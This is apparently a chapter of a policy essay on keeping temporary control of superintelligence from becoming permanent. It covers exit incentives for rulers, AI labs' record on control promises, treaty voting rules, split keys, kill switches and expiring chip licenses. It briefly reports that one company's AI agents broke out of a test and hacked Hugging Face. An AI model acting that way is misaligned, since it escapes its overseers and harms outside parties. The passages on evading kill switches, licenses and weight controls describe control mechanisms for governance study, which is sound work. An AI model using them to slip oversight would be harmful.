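Gambia's Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in a 1994 coup, unexpectedly lost an election in December 2016 and conceded the next day. Within a week, a leading figure in the winning coalition told a newspaper that Jammeh would be prosecuted within a year. Two days after the interview appeared, Jammeh rejected the result. He left for Equatorial Guinea in January 2017, only after West African troops had crossed the border. The timing suggests that the threat of prosecution helped change his mind, though he may have had other reasons too.

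Immunity would calm such fears, but a ruler who expects it has less reason to behave well in office. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found evidence of both effects by comparing rulers before and after 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, on a Spanish warrant. Before then, rulers responsible for atrocities went into exile about as often as other rulers. Afterwards they were about six times less likely to go, presumably because exile no longer protected them. But rulers also became less likely to commit mass atrocities.

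A designer can avoid part of the dilemma by attaching conditions to immunity. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission offered amnesty for political crimes only to people who disclosed them in full, and granted it to 849 of 7,112 applicants. Immunity for the head of an AI project could cover dangerous decisions that the head reported at the time, exclude anything done to prolong the project, and lapse if the head stayed a day past the deadline. In the earlier worked example, with a 25% chance of prosecution, the holder would give up power only if the chance of removal was at least 40%. If conditional immunity cut the chance of prosecution to 5%, a 27% chance of removal would be enough.

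The holder also has to believe the offer. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003 as part of a deal to end a civil war. Nigeria gave him up in 2006 after Liberia's new president asked for him, and he is serving a 50-year sentence for war crimes. Few people would regret that outcome, but it made later offers like this harder to believe.

Money seems to help less. Since 2007 the Mo Ibrahim Foundation has offered $5 million to African leaders who govern well and leave on time, but in most years it has found no winner. Niger's Mahamadou Issoufou won the 2020 prize after respecting his term limit, but soldiers overthrew his elected successor in 2023. A few million dollars may reward a leader who was leaving anyway, but it is tiny compared with what a ruler can take from a country, let alone the value of controlling superintelligence.

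### Washington's two resignations

People who think good character is enough usually cite George Washington. He returned his commission as commander in chief to Congress in December 1783 and left the presidency in March 1797 after two terms, although no law limited how long he could serve.

Washington's character surely mattered. In March 1783, unpaid officers at his camp in Newburgh, New York, were circulating a call to defy Congress, and he talked them out of it. Other victorious generals took power for themselves. Agustín de Iturbide led the army that won Mexico's independence in 1821 and became the country's emperor in 1822.

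But leaving was also easy for Washington, who had little to gain by keeping power. By the end of 1783 Britain had signed the peace treaty and withdrawn from New York, most of his soldiers had gone home, and Congress could hardly pay the rest. The thirteen states had their own taxes and militias and held most of the country's power, so a dictator would have had to conquer them. Washington missed his large estate, and nobody wanted to put him on trial. When he left the presidency in 1797, he was 65 and tired of attacks in the press, and he had already tried to retire after his first term.

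Washington's case therefore fits both the view that character is enough and the view that circumstances decide. Testing which view is right would require a man of his character with a loyal army, a full treasury and enemies waiting to prosecute him. The head of an AI project that had just overtaken the rest of the world would be much closer to that situation than to Washington's.

His example did influence people with less restraint. Presidents observed the two-term custom until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944, and Americans wrote the limit into the Constitution in 1951. A good first holder of power may set a useful precedent, but this one lasted partly because the early presidents had too little power to break it easily.

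### Choosing the person and the terms of service

The best evidence that a candidate will leave is probably that they have already left a powerful job on time when they could have stayed. A career, a reputation and friends outside the project also help, because they make leaving more attractive. Founders of AI companies are weak candidates on these tests, since most have never given up control of anything so valuable, and their wealth and standing depend on what they would have to hand over.

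The appointing body could also choose by lot from a shortlist of qualified people. Venice mixed lotteries with votes to choose its doge for more than five centuries, mainly to stop any family from fixing the result. A lottery makes years of campaigning for the job less worthwhile and gives the winner less reason to think they alone deserve it. Bendahan and colleagues' experiments with randomly chosen leaders showed that it can't do more than that.

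Fehr and colleagues think their results strengthen the case for term limits. Short terms may not prevent corruption, since Bendahan's students grew greedier within a single session, but they give the holder less time to replace the guards, engineers and auditors who could still refuse an order. A designer should therefore estimate how long that replacement would take and make the term shorter. If it could take eight months, a one-year term is too long. But a head who leaves after six months may never understand the systems, and a permanent deputy who does could end up running the project.

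Rotation lets leaders give up power with some hope of returning. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that this hope makes would-be authoritarian presidents more likely to obey a term limit that forces them out only temporarily. Meanwhile, other political forces have time to grow stronger. Switzerland goes further by rotating its presidency each year among the seven members of its governing council, and its presidents are little known abroad. Putin's return in 2012 shows the danger of letting a departing leader choose a temporary successor, so the holder of an AI monopoly should have no say in who comes next.

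Rotation also gives everyone waiting for another turn a reason to keep a supposedly temporary project going. It could therefore make the monopoly harder to end, even if it makes each head easier to replace. Rotation is useful during the acute risk period, but the people in the rotation should not vote on whether that period is over.

The terms of exit need to be settled before anyone takes the job, while other people still have bargaining power. Several governments could guarantee the conditional immunity jointly, so that one government could not cancel it by changing its mind. The experiments on delegation also suggest that a former head should leave completely. A former head who sat on the successor's board would see every decision but always be overruled, and that experience led bosses in Zurich to take control back.

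The deputies need a similar offer. If they helped make the reckless decisions, they have as much to fear from a new government as the head does, and without protection they may refuse to let the head leave.

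## Checking AI developers' record on promises about control

The people who founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic worried early on about who would control very powerful AI, and each group made promises meant to bind its company. Several of those promises have since come into conflict with the companies' interests. These cases show how AI developers behave when that happens, although none involved giving up a superintelligence.

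### Musk's offer of temporary control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 its founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the money. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails. OpenAI chose the emails while Musk was suing it, so the selection probably favors its side.

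Musk proposed, in effect, a temporary centralization of control. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He would have the right to appoint four directors, while Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman would hold three seats. New investors and independent members would then join until the board had 12 or 16 people and Musk's influence had fallen to about 25%. He gave no date for this. Under his plan, each new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every addition and kept their majority indefinitely.

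In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they feared he would keep absolute control of OpenAI as it neared AGI, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had argued that the two men's greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. They also admitted that they hadn't pressed him on control because they were drawn by the prospect of getting rich within two or three years. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

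Documents from the later trial support their account. PC Gamer quotes a summary of one meeting in which the two men's non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified that Musk had talked about perhaps passing control to his children, though Altman was a defendant with a reason to make Musk look bad. The founders refused Musk's offer, so nobody knows whether he would have kept his word.

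### The profit cap and the promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

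OpenAI made itself the judge of whether a rival was close enough, was safe enough and had the right values. A company that wants to keep racing can nearly always find fault with a competitor on one of these points. OpenAI has never announced that any rival met the conditions.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five new principles without repeating the promise. He expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further, which is a weaker commitment. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. Yet only six months earlier, OpenAI had agreed with California to keep publishing the Charter as a description of how it would pursue its mission. The promise is still formally in place, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

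OpenAI's other early promise was to cap investors' profits. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm in which its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. When announcing the arm, OpenAI (2019) reserved the right to change the structure as the world changed. It negotiated later caps investor by investor, and Altman apparently said in 2021 that they were in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited both the cap and the promise to help rivals as checks on OpenAI's incentives.

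OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025. Such a cap matters only if a company becomes enormously valuable, and OpenAI dropped it when that had begun to look likely. In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the foundation is now the largest charity in the country. But if OpenAI ever captures a large part of the world economy, investors will keep most of the wealth that the cap would have sent to the nonprofit.

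### Whether the nonprofit kept control

The nonprofit's board used its power over the company to fire Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal right to remove him but couldn't keep him out, because the staff and the main investor sided with him. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the episode set off the company's effort to restructure.

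OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI revised it after the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

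Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. These terms are the strongest of any promise here, though the memorandum sets no penalty.

The OpenAI foundation's control of the company depends on a special class of shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that these shares would let the foundation control the company's board even if it sold its whole 26% stake. But the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to give the shares up, and most of that board's members are also directors of the company. California would receive a warning, but it would have to go to court to stop the board from giving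 them up.

Both states also required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) called this the bare minimum, since it left nine of the 11 directors on both boards. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That is a fair summary of the nonprofit's public record, but Christiano looks less compliant than most appointees. The day after his appointment, he described OpenAI's safety efforts as inadequate.

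Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original promise. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury there was no record of the company promising Musk that it would stay a nonprofit forever (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and Musk said he would appeal.

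The deadlines in that case are a warning to anyone drafting a promise about AI, because a holder that drifts from its promise slowly enough can outlast the right to sue. Musk's claims were in time only if the harm behind them occurred after cutoff dates ranging from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he didn't grasp the full extent of the change until 2023. A charter could preserve the right to sue by requiring the holder to certify its compliance every year and letting each false certificate start a new period for lawsuits.

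### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, on terms that reportedly included an ethics board and a ban on military uses of its technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. The founders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure for DeepMind, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused, and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff in April that the talks were over.

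By then the founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. If DeepMind had become independent, Google would have had to keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled. The founders' best chance to secure independence was before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and in 2025 it dropped its own public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

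### Anthropic's trust and its abandoned pause

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to the company, this happened in April 2026, well before the deadline. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

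In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025 it kept a less demanding promise from the same policy by putting stricter safeguards on a new model that it could not prove was below the danger threshold. But in February 2026, less than three years after promising to pause, it rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to do so even if competitors did not. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and the trust did not prevent the change.

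Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that the change showed safety methods were falling behind AI's capabilities. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever prompting a warning.

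Anthropic's argument may well be right as a matter of policy, and the company has since delayed training voluntarily. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023. A holder of centralized power could make the same argument on the last day of its term, since some foreign rival will nearly always be less careful.

### What happened to the promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic as its employees have, and Altman promised to match him. The case for such access had strengthened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

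Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control." Yet two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* said that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and it seems to have softened its position within days. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results.

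Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with before. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first evaluator Anthropic named is Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months. They can publish unfavorable findings and explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. But they can't use what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's pledge.

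OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord doesn't specify how outside auditors should work, and signing it seems to have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from the more precise pledge.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for future access. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

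Employees may be even more exposed. OpenAI fired three in October, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

### What so few cases can show

| Promise | Date | Outside enforcer | Penalty | Result by early December 2026 |
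|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's control of OpenAI would fade (2017) | None | None | None | Founders refused the offer |
| OpenAI would help a safer rival (2018) | None | Attorneys general, weakly, since 2025 | None set | Untested, missing from the 2026 principles |
| OpenAI would cap investors' profits (2019) | None | Attorneys general | None set | Abolished in 2025 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control (2025) | None | Attorneys general | None set | Held so far |
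| OpenAI would add a second nonprofit-only director (2025) | October 2026 | Attorneys general | None set | Kept |
| Google would give DeepMind an ethics board (2014) | None | None known | None known | Membership never disclosed |
| Anthropic's trust would elect most directors (2023) | Within four years | None | None | Kept early |
| Anthropic would pause without adequate safeguards (2023) | None | None | None | Dropped in 2026 |
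| Anthropic would embed evaluators (2026) | None | None | None | Begun, with full publication rights for some |
| OpenAI would embed evaluators (2026) | None | None | None | Begun, with narrower access |
| Companies would use outside auditors under the White House accord (2026) | None | None | None | Begun at Anthropic and OpenAI |

Both promises with a deadline were kept, but they were also among the least demanding. Appointing a director is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than halting its research, so we can't tell from the table whether the deadlines made the difference. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI is better evidence for outside enforcement, because the company had a strong reason to end that control and gave up the attempt under pressure from the attorneys general of two states. But they also let the company drop its profit cap, which shows that an enforcer can bargain away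 part of a promise to save the rest.

These companies chose what to promise, and they drew attention partly because their promises were unusual. Their founders worried more about AI than most executives do, which suggests that other developers might do worse. But reporters pay more attention to broken promises than to kept ones. The voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 provide a somewhat broader sample. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports an average compliance score of 53%, with individual companies ranging from 17% to 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, though a company that kept its security measures secret might score badly even if they were good.

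This record shows that people who seem to have meant a promise can drop it lawfully, and with a respectable argument, once keeping it becomes a burden. It doesn't give us a probability that a developer would give up control of a superintelligence. A designer could get better evidence by making a holder's obligations fall due in stages, each more demanding than the last. For example, the holder might have to admit inspectors in the third month, move a quarter of its computers into foreign custody in the sixth, and accept an outside veto on new training runs in the ninth. If it missed a deadline, others would find out while they could still act.

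## Dividing control among several holders

A promise to give power back is safer if no single holder can run, copy or keep the system without the others. In the earlier worked example, three holders who all had to consent rarely gained by keeping power, as long as two of them could not shut out the third. Votes, keys and machines are the main tools for preventing two holders from doing so.

### A treaty with nine founders

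Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the terms of the most detailed plan of this kind, a treaty for an organization called Intelsat for AGI, and includes a plain-English draft of the treaty in an appendix. The paper is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the organization. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan could only join later, because Forethought thinks making it a founder would keep China out. Members would need the project's approval to train their own large models. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

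Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that obey the project's rules would share another 10% without paying. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, including what values the AI follows, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

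Half the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the consent of six founders. The arrangement would be interim, and members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

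### Counting the votes

The United States holds 52% of the equity, so it can pass any ordinary motion alone, and no motion can pass without its support. The draft does not list choosing the project's managers or guards as a major decision, so the United States could presumably pick them all.

For a major decision, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The other eight founders together hold 15, just enough to supply them. If they divide their shares equally, each has a little under 1.9 points, and the United States would need votes from outside the group if even one founder refused. The founders' own rule also requires six of the nine to consent, so any four can block a major decision outright, even if they hold only 7.5% of the votes.

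The treaty text in the appendix omits the main proposal's rule about founders' consent and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. It also leaves out the kill switches and the encrypted weights. A government that signed the text as it stands would get almost none of the protections in the main proposal.

The draft also does not specify whether non-voting equity counts toward the total used to calculate vote shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision alone under the appendix's rule. It could have the same share on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. The free shares may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and some countries receiving the shares would not be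 members.

| Shares left out of the count | Votes in total | US share | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | No |
| Free shares | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Company or unsold shares | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The simplest fix is to require a fixed share of votes from other countries, as the original Intelsat satellite consortium did. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the consortium's important decisions at first needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Under this kind of rule, American votes alone can never be enough, however the project counts the other votes.

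### If the members never agree

The draft sets a deadline for definitive arrangements but no default outcome. If the members missed the deadline, the interim arrangements would probably continue, because nothing in the text ends them. The United States would keep its 52% and could veto any amendment, so it would have little reason to accept a smaller share.

The deadline is uncertain because the five years begin when the project develops AGI, and an expert committee decides, if necessary, when that has happened. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee. If an ordinary majority does, the United States would choose the people who make that decision. Five years is also a very long time if AI is improving itself, and the other founders may have nothing left to bargain with by then.

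Dissolving the project at the deadline would be a clearer default, but any member that wanted the race to resume could then get its way by stalling. As a compromise, the project could keep running the models it had already deployed but could not train stronger ones or give its AI new permissions. Every member would then lose something by delaying, and the one hoping to pull furthest ahead would lose most. The freeze would still need to be enforced.

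### Splitting the key to the weights

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, in effect a very large secret number. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same proposal, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. This method splits a secret, such as a key, into parts so that a chosen number of them can restore it, but any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

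In a simple example, the key is split into three parts, any two of which are enough to recover it. Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The three holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the key, which is its height at x = 0. One holder alone has a single point, and lines through that point can have any height at x = 0.

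For six parts out of nine, the computer uses a curve instead of a line:

$$y = k + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5$$

Here k is the key, the other five coefficients are random, and each founder gets one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, while five are compatible with every possible key. (Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so that the size of a part gives nothing away.)

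Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine founders, 28 exclude the United States. Any of these 28 groups could unlock the weights without American consent, even though the voting rules give the United States a veto over releasing them. The project could fix this by encrypting the weights a second time with a key that only the United States holds. If four founders lost their parts by accident or destroyed them deliberately, the weights would be unrecoverable.

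The project's computers have to decrypt the model's weights to run them, and a project that uses its AI all day cannot consult six governments before every query. The weights would probably stay decrypted for weeks at a time, and anyone who copied them then could run the model without the founders. New weights are also usable during training, before anyone has encrypted them.

Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to steal a copy of a powerful model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining the weights to a few sites whose security other parties can check, but warns that protecting them against the most capable states could take many years. Proving afterwards that no copy is left would be harder still. A split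 key is therefore best suited to a model that the project keeps in storage, such as one that proved too dangerous to use.

### Shared kill switches

Forethought proposes the kill switches in case the United States takes full control of the data centers after creating AGI. It does not specify how many leaders would have to act together. If one is enough, any member could demand more money or better access by threatening to shut the project down.

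Suppose that in any year each of the nine founders has a 5% chance of wanting to use the switch for selfish reasons. Suppose also that if the United States broke the treaty, each of the other eight would have a 50% chance of being willing to act. If they all decide independently, the results are:

| Founders needed | Chance of selfish use in a year | Chance of use after a US breach |
|---|---|---|
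| 1 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 7% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 64% |

Two or three looks like a better choice than one or four. The percentages are invented, though, and allies do not decide independently. If the United States could frighten one of them into doing nothing, it could probably frighten several, so the last column is likely too optimistic.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the project's processors and could destroy only those. This would make blackmail less effective, but the United States would keep its own processors, which might be half the total.

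The switches also conflict with good security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends disconnecting the data centers where training happens from outside networks, which rules out shutting them down remotely. In her plan for an American government project, the president would have to send the order through a designated person inside the project. In a shared project, a foreign prime minister would also need such a person, working in a building with American guards. A government planning to seize the building would presumably detain that person first.

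### Chips whose licenses expire

A host government can block an order to stop, but it cannot easily forge permission to continue. In Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), AI chips stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their license. The process has five steps:

1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number that it has never used before.
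2. The chip's owner sends this number to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer uses a secret key to sign a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The security block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing some job that the chip cannot work without, such as routing data.

Each chip would contain thousands of these blocks. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. It would be much easier to steal the authorizer's secret key and use it to sign unlimited licenses. *Resourced Authority* (2026) therefore calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority."

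Petrie does not specify who should authorize the chips, but suggests requiring several independent parties to use the key together. In a temporary project, the founders could sign each week's licenses jointly. If the host then seized a data center, its chips would run for at most another week. One-day licenses would protect better against seizure, but a damaged cable or a dispute between ministries could stop the whole project.

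The founders must also decide what needs a license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that requiring a license for all use of a chip makes the license a remote off-switch, whereas a narrower rule might cover only very large training runs. The narrower rule gives a blackmailer less to threaten, because hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models. But it would not stop a holder from using an existing model to stay in power.

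Aarne and Petrie consider chips that enforce rules several governments have signed. All the governments must approve any change, and each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. A government could secretly find a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign new rules, so that everyone else's chips would stop working when the old rules expired. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. With only three blocs, though, two could still act together against the third.

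This solution creates a problem for temporary centralization, because a majority could keep extending the interim rules and so prolong the monopoly indefinitely. The founders could allow only two extensions, after which the chips could revert to what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, which would always permit small computations but could block frontier research. That would be a good default for the draft treaty, and the chips would apply it automatically. Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

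### Approval inside the project

Partners can withhold consent only from actions they know about. If an engineer wanted to copy the weights to another data center, the project's computers could block the transfer until three people from different teams and member countries had signed the request, and then record in a log who asked, who signed and what happened. Each log entry would include a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to recompute every later one, and partner governments that kept daily copies of the log would see the difference.

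Such a log is only as reliable as the software that writes it, so replacing that software should require several signatures too. Partners also need inspectors in the building, because the log would not record a copy that someone made by opening a machine and removing its memory.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how an American project could divide authority over safety. A board of technical experts would vote before each training run, after its main part, before the project used the model internally and before the model received new permissions. Each step would require a supermajority, but a single junior engineer could immediately halt a training run through a designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. An internal audit team would check whether everyone followed the rules, and a separate team would estimate the danger.

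Making it easy to stop and hard to continue is also a sensible principle for temporary power. But Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly leaves the concentration of power outside her report, and she wants the board to judge technical safety rather than how the government uses its AI. A president with a safe and obedient AI could refuse to give up control without breaking any of the rules she proposes. A shared project could add a test at each of these votes, in which partner governments stop some of the computers to show that they still can.

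### Whether breaking the agreement would pay

These devices do not have to be perfect, because they only have to make cheating a bad bet. Aarne and Petrie model an AI agreement between two rival blocs. Cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins a race that doesn't, neither gains by cheating as long as

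$$W(1-d)p < 1.$$

With the example values W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds if p, the host's chance of winning after seizing the data centers, is below 74%. If p were 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2, so the host would cheat. If split keys and expiring licenses cut p to 60%, cheating would be worth only 0.81, and the agreement would hold.

The result depends heavily on how much the host wants to win. If W is 2, p has to be below 56%, and if W is 5, it has to be below about 22%. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it permanent supremacy might set W much higher than 1.5. The model also assumes that the two blocs start out evenly matched, whereas the leader of a centralized project would already be ahead.

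Aarne and Petrie add that hardware controls can make cheating more rewarding. If countries only promise to follow the rules, the others can drop them as soon as they catch a cheat. If chips enforce the rules, a country that secretly bypasses the controls gets a longer lead, because its rivals need time to remove the controls from their own chips.

Keys and licenses protect the members from one another but do little to protect outsiders, because members can also cheat together. The United States and five other founders could unlock the weights and satisfy the founders' rule. If all founders other than the United States held equal shares, these six would need only about five more percentage points of the vote for a two-thirds majority. With that majority, they could make the monopoly permanent and divide the profits.

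Giving a say to countries that gain nothing from the monopoly would help. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one collective approver. An essential chip supplier left outside the project could also apply pressure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain each depend on only one to three companies. However, cutting off supplies does not disable chips the project already has.

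### What exists in 2026

Splitting a cryptographic key among several holders is an established technique. For years, the organization that coordinates internet addresses has divided the backup for one of its most important keys among seven people, any five of whom can restore it. Nobody has shown that the same method could keep nine governments in joint control of an AI in constant use.

Chip licensing is much less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the H100 already counts its own operations but would need additional logic to enforce a license's limit. Software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies is feasible in the near term, while highly tamper-resistant hardware for the same check still needs research. Petrie's security blocks are a design for future chips. He has also proposed a version of the off-switch that uses the security features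 of existing chips, which would be the quickest to introduce but easier to defeat by physical attack.

Even if manufacturers adopted these controls, older chips without them would stay in use for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing power will remain outside such controls during the transition. A holder with a stolen copy of the weights could run the model on those older chips, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

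The draft treaty and the shared kill switches are also still proposals, so a project founded in the next year or two would have to depend mainly on voting rules, inspectors and the location of its computers. Its founders could put more than half of the computers outside the strongest member's territory, in countries that would be willing to cut off their electricity.

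## Using AI systems to enforce the promise

A holder whose AI does all its work no longer depends on people who might refuse an order. Some researchers think AI systems could refuse instead. The founders of a temporary project would give certain AI systems, called the enforcer here, the job of ending the holder's control on agreed terms. At the deadline, the enforcer would stop obeying the holder and transfer the holder's computers and keys to the lawful recipients. If this worked, the holder could not break its promise.

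### How AI could make an arrangement last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, contains the fullest argument that AI could bind people this firmly. It is about *lock-in*, where an important feature of the future becomes very hard to change. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, but they make no claim about how likely anyone is to do so.

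Such an institution would first have to preserve a precise statement of its goal. Written charters leave out a lot, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An AI could discuss many borderline cases with the founders, and the institution could then save exact copies of it. Keeping several copies would make accidental damage unlikely to destroy the record. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance of losing a majority would be about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

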